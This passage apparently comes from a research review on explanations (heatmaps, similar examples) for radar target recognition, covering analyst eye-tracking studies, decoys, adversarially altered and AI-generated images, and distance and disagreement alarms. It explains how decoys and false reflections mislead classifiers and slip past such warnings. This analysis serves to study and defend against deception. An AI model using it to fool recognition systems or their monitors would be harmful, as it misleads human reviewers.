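Online workers may respond to a highlight differently from people who read radar images every day. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared three groups of eight people at Sandia National Laboratories. The first group were professional analysts of SAR images. The second, mostly radar engineers, worked with such images regularly but did not search them for targets. The third had never seen a SAR image.

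Each person examined 20 pairs of images for up to 45 seconds. Each pair had an ordinary radar image and a change image made by comparing radar passes over the same place at different times. Half of the pairs contained a target, a particular kind of change on the ground. Participants had no help from recognition software. A camera tracked their eyes as they searched.

| | Analysts | Regular users | Novices |
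|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Average time per pair | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time until first look at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of gaze in the target area | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Gaze explained by visual prominence (r²) | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The last row comes from a comparison with a standard computer model of what catches the eye. The model uses only brightness, colour and orientation, and ignores the task. For each of the ten pairs with a target, the researchers calculated how much of the image's visual prominence lay in the target area and how much of each group's gaze fell there. The two were closely related for novices, so they mostly found the targets that stood out. They were almost unrelated for analysts, who looked at the target area whether or not it stood out.

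The results for shadows support this. Shadows stand out in radar images but were of little use for this task. Removing them from the model's map made its match with the analysts' gaze 3.3 times as strong and slightly weakened its match with the novices' gaze. This part of the analysis covered only three analysts and three novices.

Heatmaps slowed the sonar operators down, which suggests that trained people do not simply ignore them. A red patch stands out on a grey radar image and would probably draw a novice's eyes, but an analyst might still find it easier to look elsewhere. If so, training would limit both the help and the harm that a heatmap can do, though Matzen and colleagues did not test added highlights.

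The findings about shadows should not be applied to vehicle recognition. Analysts had good reason to ignore shadows when looking for changes on the ground, but a vehicle's shadow can show its height and outline, and a network can recognise most MSTAR vehicles from their shadows. An analyst may therefore have reason to take seriously a heatmap that highlights a vehicle's shadow.

### Expertise and the type of sensor

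Experience with radar made a large difference to accuracy, but it is less clear how much daily practice added. The regular users were almost as accurate as the analysts. The difference was not significant, though with eight people in each group the study could easily have missed a real one. The clearest benefit of daily practice was speed. Even the analysts were wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with half for guessing, so an explanation could still help or mislead a professional.

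Expertise may also change which explanations are useful. A novice who cannot tell a vehicle from a bright rock might benefit from a highlight that shows where the object is. An analyst can already see the object, so a reference image recorded from the right angle might help more. Reference images are riskier for novices, who cannot judge which differences matter. No experiment has compared these formats across levels of expertise on radar images, and Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much their highlights would help experts.

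The effect of the sensor is hard to separate from that of expertise. Someone without training will probably find a camera image easier to interpret than a radar image of the same vehicle, and will be more willing to overrule the software when viewing the camera image. An analyst who works with radar every day may not show the same pattern. None of these experiments compared sensors. A study of whether radar itself makes people rely more on the software would need to compare people with equal training in each sensor, using software that is wrong equally often on both.

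These experiments cast doubt on the assumption that trained operators will benefit from a heatmap, and they show that marks on an image can steer people to the wrong place. It is still unknown how often radar analysts accept a wrong vehicle label with and without a heatmap or similar examples, which is the central question here. The mine hunters were trained and had heatmaps, but they worked with sonar, and their errors had different consequences. The radar analysts had no aid, and none of the experiments tested similar examples.

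## Decoys and deliberately altered images

The wrong labels in the experiments so far were ordinary mistakes or were introduced by the researchers. In war, an opponent may try to cause them. In *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, written for the German newspaper taz, Brüggmann (2026) reports that China supplies Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Ynetnews reports in *Not just missiles and jets* that Israel and the United States set out inflatable aircraft at their own bases to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite images.

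### What each format would show

The table assumes that the heatmap is faithful and that the software finds similar examples by comparing the network's own feature vectors.

| Case | Heatmap | Similar examples | What might warn the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target, right label | Usually on the vehicle | Real vehicles of that type | No warning needed |
| Wrong label driven by the background | On the ground or a neighbouring object | Vehicles of the nominated type in similar surroundings | Heat off the vehicle, or examples that match only in the background |
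| Look-alike | On the vehicle, often on parts that both types share | Vehicles of the nominated type that closely resemble it | A difference in detail, if the image is sharp enough |
| Good decoy | On the decoy, in the same places as on a real vehicle | Real vehicles of the nominated type | Possibly nothing |
| Digitally altered image of a real object | On the altered pixels, or scattered | Images with the wrong label, which may look nothing like the object | Odd highlights, or examples that plainly don't match |

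A heatmap depends only on the image and the network, and similar examples depend only on those and the training images. If a decoy and a real tank produced identical images, any method would return the same heatmap and the same neighbours for both. Reviewers would then accept the decoy as often as the tank, so their sensitivity (d′) for telling the two apart would be zero. A more faithful heatmap would not help, because it would correctly show in both cases that the network relied on the turret.

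Real decoys are rarely that good, and an analyst may be able to see a flaw that the network ignores. A heatmap would highlight the parts that the maker copied well, which might draw the analyst's eyes away from the flaw. Similar examples would instead show real tanks beside the decoy, and an analyst who knows tanks might notice what doesn't match, as people did with the bee-eater and the lorikeets. The task would be harder with a better decoy or a poorer image, more like telling an Eskimo dog from a malamute.

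An invented example shows how decoys reduce the value of checking where the heat is. Suppose 100 nominations labelled "tank" consist of 70 real tanks, 20 errors driven by the background and 10 decoys. The heat is on the object for 90% of the tanks, 90% of the decoys and 20% of the background errors. A reviewer who accepts only nominations with heat on the object accepts 63 tanks, 9 decoys and 4 background errors, which raises the share of real tanks from 70% to 83%. If the opponent sets out more decoys and the 100 nominations become 40 tanks, 10 background errors and 50 decoys, the same check raises the share only from 40% to 43%.

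### False reflections in radar images

No published experiment appears to have shown people decoys together with heatmaps or similar examples. The closest evidence from radar is a computer study in which no people reviewed the images. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested three networks on MSTAR image chips with one, two or three added false reflections. One false reflection lowered accuracy from at least 97% to between 38% and 48%, and three lowered it to between 8% and 17%. The vehicles were real, so the study tested altered targets rather than decoys.

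The researchers then made heatmaps that showed only the 10, 50 or 100 most influential pixels, and counted how many of the false reflections the maps marked. The ranges cover the three networks.

| False reflections per image | Found with 10 pixels | Found with 50 pixels | Found with 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7–73.6% | 81.3–90.7% | 88.7–94.4% |
| Two | 33.5–50.5% | 63.9–77.9% | 77.3–86.3% |
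| Three | 23.5–36.3% | 54.9–67.0% | 68.9–79.6% |

The chips measured 88 by 88 pixels, so 50 pixels are less than 1% of the image. Finding more than half of the false reflections with so few pixels is a good result, and it supports the idea that a heatmap can mark what caused an error. But the method was a version of Guided Backpropagation, which in some tests depends little on what a network has learned. It may therefore have found some of the false reflections only because they stood out. A comparison with the 50 brightest pixels would help settle this, but Ye and colleagues do not report one.

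A reviewer would also have trouble interpreting such a map. It always marks 50 pixels, and on an unaltered chip those would probably include genuine reflections from the vehicle. The table shows how many of the false reflections the map marked, but not how many of the marked pixels were false. The paper's illustrations show the original chip and the added reflections beside the maps, but a reviewer would have neither. They would see highlights on a vehicle, as they would expect to when the software is right. A map could therefore mark the false reflections that misled the network and still make the wrong label look well founded.

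Ye and colleagues plan to show the map only after a separate alarm has flagged the image as suspicious. A reviewer already looking for tampering might interpret the highlights quite differently, but this too needs testing with people.

### Altered photographs and natural errors

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) altered photographs to make a network mislabel them. They showed each photograph with its wrong label to five online workers and asked whether the label was relevant. At least four of the five said it was for 22.0% of the photographs. When other workers saw only the eight image segments that LIME ranked as most important, the figure rose to 30.8%.

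Stock and Cisse regard this as a benefit, because the explanation made the network's mistake easier to understand. Müller cites the same study as an example of people agreeing uncritically with wrong predictions. Either reading can be right, depending on the photograph. In one photograph, the segments revealed a tripod that was in the scene, so the label was reasonable. In others, the segments removed the context and made a wrong label such as "torch" or "honeycomb" seem plausible. Stock and Cisse do not report how common each case was. A reviewer would normally see the whole image as well as the explanation, which should make wrong labels less convincing. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, similar examples also led participants to accept more wrong labels on the altered dog photographs.

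In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) reported a result more favourable to heatmaps. Their "adversarial" images were unaltered photographs that networks confidently mislabel but people easily recognise. The researchers asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a network had given each of 89 photographs. When the network was wrong, the choice was between its label and the true one. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw heatmaps, examples or both. The examples were four training images, two for each label, that the researchers chose to teach people the network's answer. They were not the photograph's nearest neighbours.

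The next table shows how often people expected the network to be right. The figures come from the published regression model and apply to a typical participant and a typical kind of object. The sensitivity compares correct labels with adversarial errors.

| Explanation | Network right | Ordinary error | Adversarial error | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 73% | 74% | 1.27 |
| Heatmaps | 95% | 56% | 51% | 1.58 |
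| Examples | 88% | 68% | 65% | 0.82 |
| Both | 88% | 61% | 53% | 1.09 |

Heatmaps made people much more suspicious of the network's errors but hardly more suspicious of its correct labels, so sensitivity rose. They helped more with adversarial errors than with ordinary ones, but people shown heatmaps still expected the network to be right on about half of the adversarial photographs, which is no better than chance. Examples made people doubt correct labels as well as errors, and sensitivity fell. Folke and colleagues report that heatmaps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial photographs, but their published coefficients imply a little more than twice as much.

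The difference between adversarial and ordinary errors may not be reliable. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) used the same 89 photographs in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. In a pilot, they found no clear difference between the two kinds of error, so they combined them. In their main experiment, with 87 people, heatmaps again helped people predict the network's errors. But on 33 of the photographs, people who saw the heatmap predicted the network's answer less well than people who did not.

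Folke and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped because the network had relied on strange features in the adversarial photographs. People could see what the object was, so a heatmap that highlighted an odd place gave them a reason to expect the network to label it differently. With a good decoy, the reviewer and the network would both identify a tank, and the heatmap would highlight the areas the reviewer expected, so it would not help in this way.

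### What people compare a heatmap with

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of how people interpret heatmaps. People start by assuming that the network will give the answer they would give themselves. They then compare the heatmap with the area that they would have marked for each possible label, and the better match gains credibility. For the labels "tank" and "lorry", the theory gives

odds after the heatmap = odds before × exp(λ [s(tank) − s(lorry)]).

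Here, s is the similarity between the heatmap and the area that people would mark for that label, as drawn by other participants. The parameter λ, fitted to the data, sets how strongly people respond to the difference. The theory's predictions followed people's answers closely across photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

On a chip with a single vehicle, people would probably mark the same area for "tank" as for "lorry". The heatmap would then be about equally similar to both marked areas and the exponential would be close to 1, so the heatmap should hardly change people's expectations. This implies that a heatmap on a decoy is useless rather than persuasive, but the theory only predicts which label people expect the network to choose. A reviewer already knows the label and has to decide whether to accept it, and the heatmap could still make them more willing to do so.

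### Invented images

An entire image can also be fake. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) says an actor could conceivably slip AI-generated satellite images into an opponent's image supply without being noticed. Fake satellite images already circulate in public. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found watermarks from an AI image generator in images that supposedly showed Iranian decoys.

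A convincing generated tank poses the same problem for both explanation formats as a good decoy. The heatmap would highlight the tank, and the nearest training images would show real tanks. A reviewer would need to know where the image came from, which neither format shows.

### Distance as a warning

The best reply to the decoy argument is that the search for similar examples also produces a distance, and "What I Know" suggests treating an unusually large one as a warning. A developer could choose the threshold by measuring distances for real targets that were not in the training data.

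Showing the distance to the best match could work well for an unfamiliar object, such as a vehicle type missing from the library. A large distance would show the reviewer that even the best match is poor. But if the vehicle differs from the training images only in ways that the network's features don't capture, the distance will be small.

A little algebra shows what a small distance does and does not guarantee. In the usual design, the network computes the score for a label from the feature vector f by giving each number a weight and adding up the results. With w for the weights, s for the score and d for the distance between two images,

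|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × d(x, x′),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If a decoy is very close to a real tank in the training data, the network must give both nearly the same score for "tank". This says how the network treats the two images, but not whether they show the same kind of object. A reviewer might take a small distance as independent support for the label, although both come from the same features.

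However, two images with the same score for "tank" can still be far apart, because differences in their features can cancel out in the score. The distance warning could therefore expose a crude decoy even when the network confidently labels it as a tank.

A warning based on distance from the nearest training image can miss a decoy that closely resembles a real target. Suppose, in an invented example, that the warning threshold is 8 units because 95% of real tanks fall within that distance. An unfamiliar crane at 15 units sets off the warning, but a good decoy at 6 units does not. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch the decoy, but it would also flag every real tank beyond 5 units, including tanks in snow or at an unusual angle. As decoys better imitate the features the network uses, their distances become more like those of real targets, until no threshold can separate the two.

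There is little evidence on how well distance from the training images warns of wrong labels in practice. *Example-Based Explainable AI and its Application for Remote Sensing Image Classification* proposes using it to monitor a model in use, since distances may grow as new images become less like the training data. The paper does not measure how many wrong labels the warning would catch.

### An alarm based on disagreement

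Ye and colleagues did measure a related warning. Their networks are Bayesian, which means that each weight is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The software draws a set of weights, classifies the image, and repeats this several times. Its measure of unfamiliarity is

U = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the labels. Suppose that half of the runs are certain of "tank" and the other half are certain of "lorry". The average prediction is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each single prediction has an entropy of 0, so U is 1. If every run is itself evenly split between the two labels, both terms are 1 and U is 0. The measure therefore responds to disagreement between the runs, which tends to be high for images unlike the training data.

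With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the alarm detected between 66% and 86% of the altered chips. At 20%, it detected between 81% and 92%. These are useful rates, but the researchers chose each threshold using altered images of the same kind as those in the test, so a new kind of alteration might be harder to detect.

Half of the test images were altered, which would be unusual in practice. If 10 of 1,000 images were altered, an alarm that caught 80% of them at a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 8 altered images and 99 normal ones. Reviewers would soon learn that most alarms are false, and might stop taking them seriously.

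The study did not include decoys. The alarm relies on altered images being unlike anything in the training data, but a good decoy closely resembles the training images of real tanks, so the distance would probably be small and the runs would probably agree on "tank".

### Decoys that have been seen before

Decoys are easier to detect once they are known. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) argues that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. The same kind of retraining improved the excavator detector. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and presents the effect of deception on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

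Similar examples would also be more useful if the library included confirmed decoys. The software could show the most similar real tank beside the most similar known decoy, and the reviewer could look for the differences between them. If the library contains only real tanks, the reviewer cannot learn from the examples that the object might be a decoy. The comparison still depends on an image that captures those differences, and somebody has to identify the first decoys of each kind by other means, such as a second sensor or a later inspection.

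Maurin also suggests that even a failed decoy can harm the defender, because analysts spend time on it before rejecting it. If heatmaps slowed reviewers of overhead imagery as they slowed the sonar operators, an opponent with many cheap decoys would benefit from the extra time spent on explanations.
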